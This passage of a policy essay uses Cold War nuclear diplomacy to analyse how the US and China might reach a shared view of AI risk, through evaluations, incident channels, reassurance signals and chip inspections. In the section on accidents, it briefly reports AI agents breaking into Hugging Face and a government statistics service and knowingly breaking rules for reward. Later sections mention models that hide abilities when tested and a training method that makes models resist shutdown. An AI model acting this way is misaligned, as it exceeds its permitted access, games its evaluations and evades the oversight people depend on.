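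Soviet leaders could also have thought their own defence futile without accepting any of McNamara's arguments. In August 1970 the CIA reported that Moscow had scaled back its plans to defend the capital, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the system. Rani considers it about equally likely that Soviet leaders had given up on the technology or that they still had hopes for it. If they had given up, they would have signed without the scientists. If they still had hopes, the scientists' warnings were probably crucial.

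The Soviet build-up after 1972 seems at first to favour Gray. Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, according to *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), the NIPP study that disputes the action-reaction account. If American defences had been driving the build-up, a ban on them should have slowed it.

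This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agreement on offensive weapons that accompanied the treaty limited launchers but not warheads, and the United States was also putting several warheads on each missile. The figures also do not show how many the Soviet Union would have built if it had faced an American defence. The testimony of Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet official who worked on arms control, is harder to dismiss. Trachtenberg and his co-authors report him as saying that the treaty allowed the Soviet Union considerably more offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had. Kosygin had made a similar prediction about the Americans in London, saying that they would put money saved on defence into offence.

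Washington did not fully accept mutual vulnerability either. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, thinks the 1972 agreements removed any trace of a prisoner's dilemma, but also shows that in 1974 Nixon ordered plans for limited nuclear strikes and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter adopted a strategy for fighting a prolonged nuclear war. After the treaty, American war plans still opened with massive attacks on Soviet ABM sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017).

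States can sign the same treaty for different reasons, and factions within one government can support it for different reasons too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains the ABM Treaty as an agreement that satisfied people who variously wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage.

The payoffs seem to have changed more than the beliefs. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so a ban on defences no longer preserved an American lead. A race to build defences was unattractive to Moscow because American defensive technology was ahead, and Congress had made such a race nearly impossible for Washington. Each side's beliefs about the other hardly improved. According to State Department records, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat in 1969 that Moscow was very suspicious of American purposes in the talks. Leaders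 on both sides had understood since at least the mid-1960s that a war between them could quickly become nuclear. The scientists added a theory of how defences could make that danger worse, and a workable agreement for governments that had their own reasons to want one.

### The war scare of 1983

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. According to Physics Today, a group of Soviet academicians wrote to American scientists to ask whether American experts had changed their minds about missile defence. Reagan was now making Kosygin's argument that it was better to save lives than to avenge them, while Soviet scientists were defending McNamara's position.

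In 1983, relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst in twenty years. Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officers feared that these could reach their command posts in about ten minutes. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been looking for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in ministries, as part of an operation called RYaN.

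From 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters held an exercise called Able Archer 83. Staff officers used a new message format to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and worked through the stages of alert up to a simulated strike. American intelligence later reported that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert and that some had prepared nuclear bombs for use. Leonard Perroots, chief of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the alert on his own side. He did not know then how serious the Soviet preparations might be.

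Accounts still differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow was truly alarmed. But an American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war and that much of their talk of war was propaganda against the new missiles. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised that estimate and warned that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, working from Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the world was not on the brink of nuclear war. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a deputy chief of the Soviet general staff in 1983, later said he did not remember the exercise.

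Propaganda can't explain a secret alert, because propaganda needs an audience. Some Soviet commanders probably took precautions against a surprise attack. But a commander in Poland might do that routinely during any large NATO exercise, and nobody has found good evidence that the Politburo expected war that week. RYaN is better evidence of fear among Soviet leaders, since it ran for years and occupied many intelligence officers, although an agency told to look for signs of an attack will find some.

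### What Reagan wrote down

Reagan came to believe that the Soviets feared an attack, and this belief mattered more for relations between the two states than whether it was correct. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. In his memoirs he said he was surprised to learn that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of America.

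Reagan had realized that he might have misjudged the Soviets' payoffs, though his own had not changed. His diary entry comes close to describing the perceptual dilemma that Plous would soon report from his surveys. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech, imagining a Soviet couple and an American couple who shelter from the rain together and find that they have no quarrel.

The news of Soviet fear probably strengthened a wish for talks that Reagan already had. He had written a personal letter to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in 1981, and had talked privately with Dobrynin at the White House in February 1983. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in 1997 that the war scare caused Reagan's change of course. That is doubtful, because the diary entry doesn't mention Able Archer and he seems to have learned of the Soviet reaction only in 1984. Other things also weighed on him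 in the autumn of 1983. In October he saw *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Soon afterwards the Pentagon briefed him on its actual war plan.

### Nuclear winter and the Geneva statement

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations predicting that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight. Temperatures on land would fall far enough to destroy harvests, even in countries that had not been bombed. The scientists called this nuclear winter. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov reached a similar result the same year at the Soviet academy's computing centre.

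If the nuclear winter hypothesis was right, it changed the payoff for a perfect first strike. Under ordinary deterrence, an attacker suffers because the victim retaliates, so a strike that destroyed every enemy missile would leave the attacker unharmed. In a nuclear winter, the attacker would starve even if nobody shot back. A loss of control over superintelligence would likewise harm the state that caused it, even if no rival retaliated.

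Models from 1986 onwards found much less cooling, and neither government is known to have rewritten its war plans because of the research. But both leaders had heard of it. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war would have no victor, and he mentioned an old volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader a month later, said in 2000 that the models had been a great stimulus to act, though he was speaking long after the event and the recollection reflected well on him.

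Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and agreed on a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said that neither side would seek military superiority. The sentence about nuclear war is weak evidence that either man had changed his mind. Reagan had already used it in a radio address in April 1982, and Brezhnev had said in 1981 that it was dangerous madness to expect to win a nuclear war.

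The Geneva sentence mattered because Reagan and Gorbachev now said it together in a single text, which made their agreement common knowledge. Trump and Xi, by contrast, published separate accounts of their talks in Shenzhen. But signing the sentence did not require either government to give anything up, so one that hoped to frighten its rival into giving way could have signed it as readily as one that meant it. Both governments continued to build weapons.

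### Chernobyl and Reykjavik

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Although this was a single accident in peacetime, the authorities moved more than 100,000 people out of the area that year and needed large numbers of soldiers for the cleanup. Gorbachev told Soviet viewers on 14 May that the accident showed what an abyss would open if nuclear war came.

Chernobyl gave Soviet leaders an experience of radiation that computer models could not. It also discredited secrecy, because Swedish instruments detected the fallout before Moscow had admitted the accident. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on its territory, which it had resisted for decades. Gorbachev had been arguing for more openness before Chernobyl, but the accident weakened the officials who opposed him.

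Gorbachev and Reagan met again at Reykjavik in October 1986. Within two days they were talking about eliminating all their nuclear weapons in ten years. The talks broke down over SDI, Reagan's missile defense program. Gorbachev wanted to confine it to the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan's lawyers had already reinterpreted the 1972 treaty to leave room for developing missile defenses, as Burr recounts. Reagan offered to share the finished system, but Gorbachev didn't believe him, pointing out that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

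Reagan and Gorbachev each thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe and believed, more or less, that the other thought so too. They still failed to agree because they had different views of what a missile defence would do. Reagan saw it as insurance against a future madman or cheat, while Gorbachev saw it as a shield behind which a later president could attack. Agreeing that an outcome would be terrible does not help rivals choose between two theories of how to prevent it.

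In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition on SDI for intermediate-range missiles. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all of their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with each side's inspectors watching the other.

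### Money, missiles and Gorbachev

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates are a useful first test of the possible explanations.

| Possible cause | When it happened | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Able Archer and the nuclear winter papers | Late 1983 | Brezhnev and Reagan had both said that nobody could win a nuclear war |
| Pershing II missiles in Europe | From November 1983 | Moscow had rejected an American offer to abolish such missiles in 1981 |
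| Collapse of the oil price | Early 1986 | Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986 |

Of the possible explanations for the change, only the Pershing deployment came before it. When Reagan first offered to abolish intermediate-range missiles in 1981, the Soviet Union had hundreds of them in place and the United States had none, so Moscow would have given up deployed missiles in return for the cancellation of planned ones. By 1987 there were 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany and several hundred American cruise missiles across Western Europe, and the same offer was worth much more to Moscow. The deployment changed the payoffs, and the offer would then have appealed to any Soviet leader.

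But it doesn't explain why Gorbachev was the leader who accepted. His predecessors Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko also faced the Pershings, and Andropov walked out of the negotiations when the first ones arrived.

In 2000, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made the best-known case that economic pressure led to the Soviet retreat. They argued that the Soviet economy was falling further behind while carrying a military burden several times heavier than the American one, so any leader who looked at the figures would naturally retreat. Gorbachev made a similar point in private just before Reykjavik when, according to notes from a Politburo meeting, he warned that the country would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

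The Soviet economy surely explains Gorbachev's hurry, but it explains the 1987 treaty less well, since the missiles already existed and scrapping them saved little money. By most Western estimates, Soviet military spending continued to rise for a time after he took office. If he had mainly feared the cost of matching SDI, he should have held out for limits on it, but he settled without them.

Soviet scientists had given Gorbachev a reason to drop the condition. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov was the first chairman of the Committee of Soviet Scientists Against the Nuclear Threat, and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev was its vice-chairman, according to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. They and their colleagues argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a space-based defence with decoys and extra warheads at a fraction of its cost, so it did not need to build its own. Andrei Sakharov,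 the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, told a Moscow conference in February 1987 that SDI was a "Maginot line in space" and should not hold up other agreements. Gorbachev dropped the condition two weeks later. The argument that offence costs less than defence had shocked Kosygin, but now it made a concession look safe.

Gorbachev's own ideas also mattered, especially his view of the United States. Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became his adviser, noted in January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed determined to end the arms race and thought the risk small, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. The next month Gorbachev told a Party congress that security between the two powers could only be mutual. A leader who doesn't expect an attack can scrap two missiles for each one his rival scraps, because he isn't relying on them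 to deter one. Inspectors could make sure that the Americans destroyed their missiles, but they could not convince a leader who expected an attack that an unequal bargain was safe.

The rival explanations therefore account for different parts of the change. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a motive to look for a way out, and the Pershings gave him something to bargain for. Neither required him to think better of the Americans, and a more suspicious leader with the same budget might have kept his missiles and cut something else. Both governments had called nuclear war unwinnable before any of this began, so their beliefs about the danger changed least, although nuclear winter and Chernobyl probably made it more vivid. The biggest change was in how each side saw the other. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan in May 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, as he had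 said five years earlier, he said no, he had been talking about another time.

The United States withdrew from the ABM treaty in 2002 and from the INF treaty, which it accused Russia of violating, in 2019. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the Geneva sentence word for word. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert.

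## Ways to bring rival states to a shared view of AI

Shared evidence can help rival states that disagree about how dangerous AI is. Costly signals can help if each misjudges what the other wants, and inspections can help if each expects the other to cheat on a deal. By the end of 2026 the United States and China had some shared evidence, few costly signals and no inspections.

### Shared evidence about the danger

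The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, is the broadest attempt to give governments the same evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 100 experts guided it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. It makes no policy recommendations, so a government can accept its findings without committing itself to any policy.

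China has a nominee on that panel, but the United States does not. The United States backed the first edition and declined to back the second. Americans still did much of the work on the second edition. Several of its writers are at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed it. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers. Scientists in both countries therefore share a text, though the White House is free to ignore it.

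The United Nations has its own 40-member scientific panel, which presented its first findings in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among specialists who thought that views of the risks were converging, partly because of these two reports. But Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Tanner and colleagues also list shared concerns that include jobs, biosecurity, personal autonomy, deepfakes and cyberattacks, but not loss of control, the danger that determines whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

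Annual reports also go out of date quickly. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks an AI agent can handle doubles every four to seven months, so it doubles two or three times between editions.

A joint test would probably persuade more than a joint report, because each side would see the result firsthand. The United States helped found a network of government AI institutes in November 2024 that has run joint tests, but China is not a member. The American institute has agreements to examine models from five American companies before release. A Chinese state academy launched its own initiative in July 2026 to pool testing methods internationally. In 2025 the American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without Chinese participation and announced that they lagged behind American models and were less secure, which a Chinese official could easily see as advertising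 for the American models.

Unofficial meetings have gone further. In 2024 American, Chinese and other scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) quotes their statement that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The statement came more than two years before *Qiushi* printed a similar warning, though nobody has shown that one led to the other.

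In late 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. According to the Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua laid the groundwork. Brookings ran those talks, so its account deserves the same caution as the Pugwash scientists' memories of the ABM treaty. The agreement was also easy to reach because neither leader wanted to hand the decision to a machine, whereas slowing AI development would require both to give something up.

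Scientists who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is may still agree on what to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as its own research task, alongside secure facilities for running evaluations. If laboratories in both countries took up that task, they could repeat each other's experiments.

### Would an accident settle it?

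In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly violate rules to get reward. In June, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service.

These accidents do not seem to have changed Trump's mind, because in September he was still comparing fears about AI to hoaxes. But they may have influenced his officials. On 20 September in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A deadlier accident might do more. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it.

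Two rival governments could draw different conclusions from the same accident. Suppose that Washington and Beijing each put the chance that advanced AI is uncontrollable at 20 per cent, and then an American laboratory loses control of a system for a day. Washington thinks such an accident is four times as likely if AI is uncontrollable, so it should raise its estimate to 50 per cent. Beijing thinks American laboratories are so careless that the accident is only 1.2 times as likely if AI is uncontrollable, so it should raise its estimate to 23 per cent. Both governments have reasoned correctly, but their estimates were the same before the accident and now differ.

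This fits Rapley's account, in which Beijing sees runaway AI as an American problem. If an accident happened in China instead, Washington would blame Chinese carelessness and perhaps, as Tan fears, speed up to reach advanced AI first. An accident would do most to change both sides' views if it happened in a project that both had considered careful.

They could also mistake an accident for an attack. If the OpenAI model had accidentally entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead of an Australian agency's, Chinese investigators would have had to guess why an American company's model was there. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is meant for such cases. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries planned to use it for rapid warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

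The channel is still mostly a promise. The White House did not define "incident" when it announced the agreement (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). A state may also prefer to stay silent, since an alert would reveal to its rival how capable a model is and how badly its makers guarded it. And a hostile state could describe a real attack as an accident, so an alert is useful only to the extent that the recipient trusts the sender.

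### Kydd's model of reassurance

The two stag hunters did not trust each other, because each thought the other saw an arms race. In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how one state can earn another's trust by making a concession. The concession must be large enough that a hostile state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it.

Suppose a trustworthy state has the preferences of the earlier stag hunt (3 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone). A hostile state has those of the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 3 and joint restraint 2. Each state knows its own type and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. If they had only one decision to make, a trustworthy state would race, because it would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival was trustworthy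 to choose restraint.

The decision can be split into two steps. First, both states choose at the same time whether to hold back on a certain share of their programmes. After seeing each other's choice, they decide about the rest. The payoffs from each step are weighted by its size. If both hold back in the first step, each takes the other to be trustworthy, and a trustworthy state holds back again in the second. If either does not hold back in the first step, both race in the second. The table gives each type's average payoff if its rival judges it in this way.

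| Share at stake in the first step | Trustworthy state: holds back / races | Hostile state: holds back / races | Who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.35 / 1.05 | 1.30 / 1.10 | Both types |
| 40% | 1.20 / 1.10 | 1.10 / 1.20 | Only the trustworthy |
| 60% | 1.05 / 1.15 | 0.90 / 1.30 | Nobody |

In the middle row, a trustworthy state that holds back has a 25 per cent chance of meeting another trustworthy state and getting 3 throughout. Otherwise it gets 0 on the first 40 per cent of the programme and 1 on the rest, or 0.6 overall. Its average is 1.2, against 1.1 for racing from the start. A hostile state does better by racing at once, because holding back first would let it exploit a trusting rival on only the last 60 per cent of the programme.

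If the concession covers only 20 per cent of the programme, a hostile state cooperates at first and strikes later, so the concession reveals nothing. Osgood's small steps have this weakness. In this example, the concession works only if it covers between a third and a half of the programme. If each state is only 10 per cent sure that it can trust the other, the range shrinks to between 17 and 20 per cent. A government has to know roughly how much its rival distrusts it to choose a concession of the right size, which is difficult when the two governments misread each other.

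Kydd used the model to explain how Gorbachev reassured the West. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that he would cut half a million troops and asked for nothing in return. Nobody has done anything comparable with AI, but a few steps might serve the same purpose.

Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control. They compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing would show that a state wants to avoid a race. It would probably make everyone safer, but it seems a weak signal in Kydd's sense. As they say themselves, no state wants its rival to lose control, so even a hostile state would share the research to protect itself.

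Letting the rival buy advanced chips is a larger concession. A state set on winning would be unlikely to make it, and Rendall and colleagues take Washington's repeated loosening of its export controls as a sign that it has not consistently been racing. But Beijing could attribute the sales to lobbying by chip makers, and Washington tightened the controls again in November. Chips also help the buyer race, so selling them adds to the danger if it fails to reassure the rival.

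A better signal might be to leave a large computing site idle for a fixed period and let the rival check. But a hostile state with a six-month lead might do the same, since it could stop for one month and still be ahead. The leading state therefore has to give up more than the state behind it to be believed.

### Inspections and secrets

A state that trusts its rival now may still want to check on it later. Katzke and Futerman draw on a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare when arms races waste so much money. They argue that inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. For example, an inspector who confirms that an army lacks one weapon may learn where it keeps the others.

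The earlier prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the trade-off. Joint restraint is worth 2 to each state, racing alone 3 and a joint race 1. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and a cheat who is caught ends up in a joint race. Cheating is then worth 3 − 2*d* on average, so each state does better by keeping the agreement if *d* is above one half. But inspections also expose secrets, which reduces the agreement's value to each state by *k*. The agreement is then worth 2 − *k*, which is better than a joint race only if *k* is below 1. The two states can agree if some form of inspection meets both conditions. If every method that catches more than half of cheats also has a *k* above 1, they will race, although both would prefer to stop.

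Inspections can be less reliable in a stag hunt and still work because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a state cheats only if it expects the other to cheat. For example, a state might need to be 50 per cent sure that its rival won't cheat, but be only 30 per cent sure. If an inspection that would miss four cheats in ten finds nothing, the state should be about 52 per cent sure, which is enough for it not to cheat.

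In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used in the rest of society. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because superintelligence does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it. States could further protect their secrets by keeping the chips that train such systems separate from those that run military software.

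Satellites show where a site is but not what its chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model that it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints match the record, by rerunning short pieces of it.

If the rerun is done on machines that both sides trust, the rival can confirm that the developer kept to the rules without learning how the model works. The sample can be small. If a state secretly uses 10,000 of its million declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

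Inspectors would miss a forbidden training run on undeclared chips, so they would also have to follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Whistleblowers and outside auditors could fill some of the gaps. Other proposals would limit the connections between groups of chips, so that they could serve customers but not train a large model together. Separating training from use in this way is becoming less useful, because Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, including from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not count.

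Inspections are still closer to being technically feasible than politically acceptable. The published terms of the September agreement include none. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which would presumably rule out a joint inspectorate. Allan Krass wrote of nuclear weapons that verification can only help states that already recognise an arms race as futile and dangerous. If this also holds for AI, rival states would need a shared view of it before inspections could help.

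### Feigned fear

Even a government that plans to race gains when its rival holds back, so it has a reason to exaggerate its fear of AI. An American official who suspects such exaggeration can dismiss the *Qiushi* article even if it is sincere.

A state's warning is more informative if the state first accepts a limit on itself, as in Kydd's model. The state could also share an experiment that the rival's scientists can run on their own systems. If a Chinese laboratory found that a certain training method makes models resist being switched off, Americans could test the method themselves rather than trust the laboratory. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these exchanges.

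### Agreeing on the wrong game

Two governments that come to hold the same honest view of the danger may still race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose two states are level in the race and put C at 0.2 and 0.6. They read the same report and both settle on 0.7, so each is now more worried than before. But restraint requires a C above 0.76, so they race as before, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They would need a deal with inspections, or a guarantee for the loser, to get out of the prisoner's dilemma.

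Rival states might also come to agree that they are in an arms race. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as finding that the story that China is rushing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they profit from the story much as the US Air Force profited from claims of a missile gap.

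A story like this can change a rival's payoff table without changing its opinion of the danger. Suppose Beijing has a C of 0.5 and thinks the loser would keep 40 per cent of the prize. Defeat then lies 40 per cent of the way from victory to catastrophe, and Beijing is in a stag hunt. If American speeches convince it that the winner takes everything, defeat lies 67 per cent of the way to catastrophe, and Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma. Washington and Beijing would then share a view of the game and be worse off as a result.

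The shared view can also be false. If the true C is 3 and both states put it at 0.5, both race, and each gets −0.03 instead of the 0.50 that joint restraint would have brought. Joint testing could produce such an error. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, so dangerous abilities may stay hidden until release. Two governments that ran the same flawed test together would reassure each other. It seems safer to have separate teams that publish their methods and try to prove each other wrong, even if this takes longer to produce agreement. (A shared exaggeration of the danger would do harm too, by delaying new medicines, for example.)

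### Why private agreement is not enough

Two governments can each decide privately that AI is a stag hunt and still race, because their agreement is not common knowledge. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed how a lack of common knowledge can prevent coordination, using a game in which messages between the players sometimes get lost.

Suppose A and B both have the first stag hunt's payoffs, so each will hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other will too. A used to think it was in an arms race but has secretly changed its mind. It tells B through a private channel that loses one message in ten. B confirms receipt, A confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost.

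1. If B hears nothing, it concludes that A has probably not changed its mind, and it races.
2. If A hears nothing back, either its message or B's confirmation went astray. The first is slightly more likely, at 53 per cent, because B can confirm only a message that arrives. A is therefore at most 47 per cent sure that B will hold back, and it races.
3. If B has confirmed A's message and hears nothing more, it reasons in the same way. Its confirmation was probably lost, which would leave A in the position just described, so B races too.

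The same argument applies after any number of messages. The states race even though both want to hold back and each may know that the other does.

A public statement can create common knowledge between rival governments, because each sees the other make it and knows that the other is watching. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' September texts, which describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" in almost the same words, apart from the name of the technology. The texts make it common knowledge that the two governments intend to talk. Neither names a danger, so an American planner still cannot be sure that Beijing fears a loss of control, or that Beijing knows Washington fears one. A joint sentence naming the danger, like the one from Geneva in 1985, would fill that gap, though it would be just as easy to sign. If inspectors from each country worked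 in the other's data centres, the restraint itself would become common knowledge.

How much of this two states need depends on how frightened they are. When C is 1.5 and σ is 0.2, a state will hold back if it is at least about 30 per cent sure that its rival will too. After sending one message and getting no reply, A is still 47 per cent sure that B received it. That is enough for both to hold back without any ceremony.
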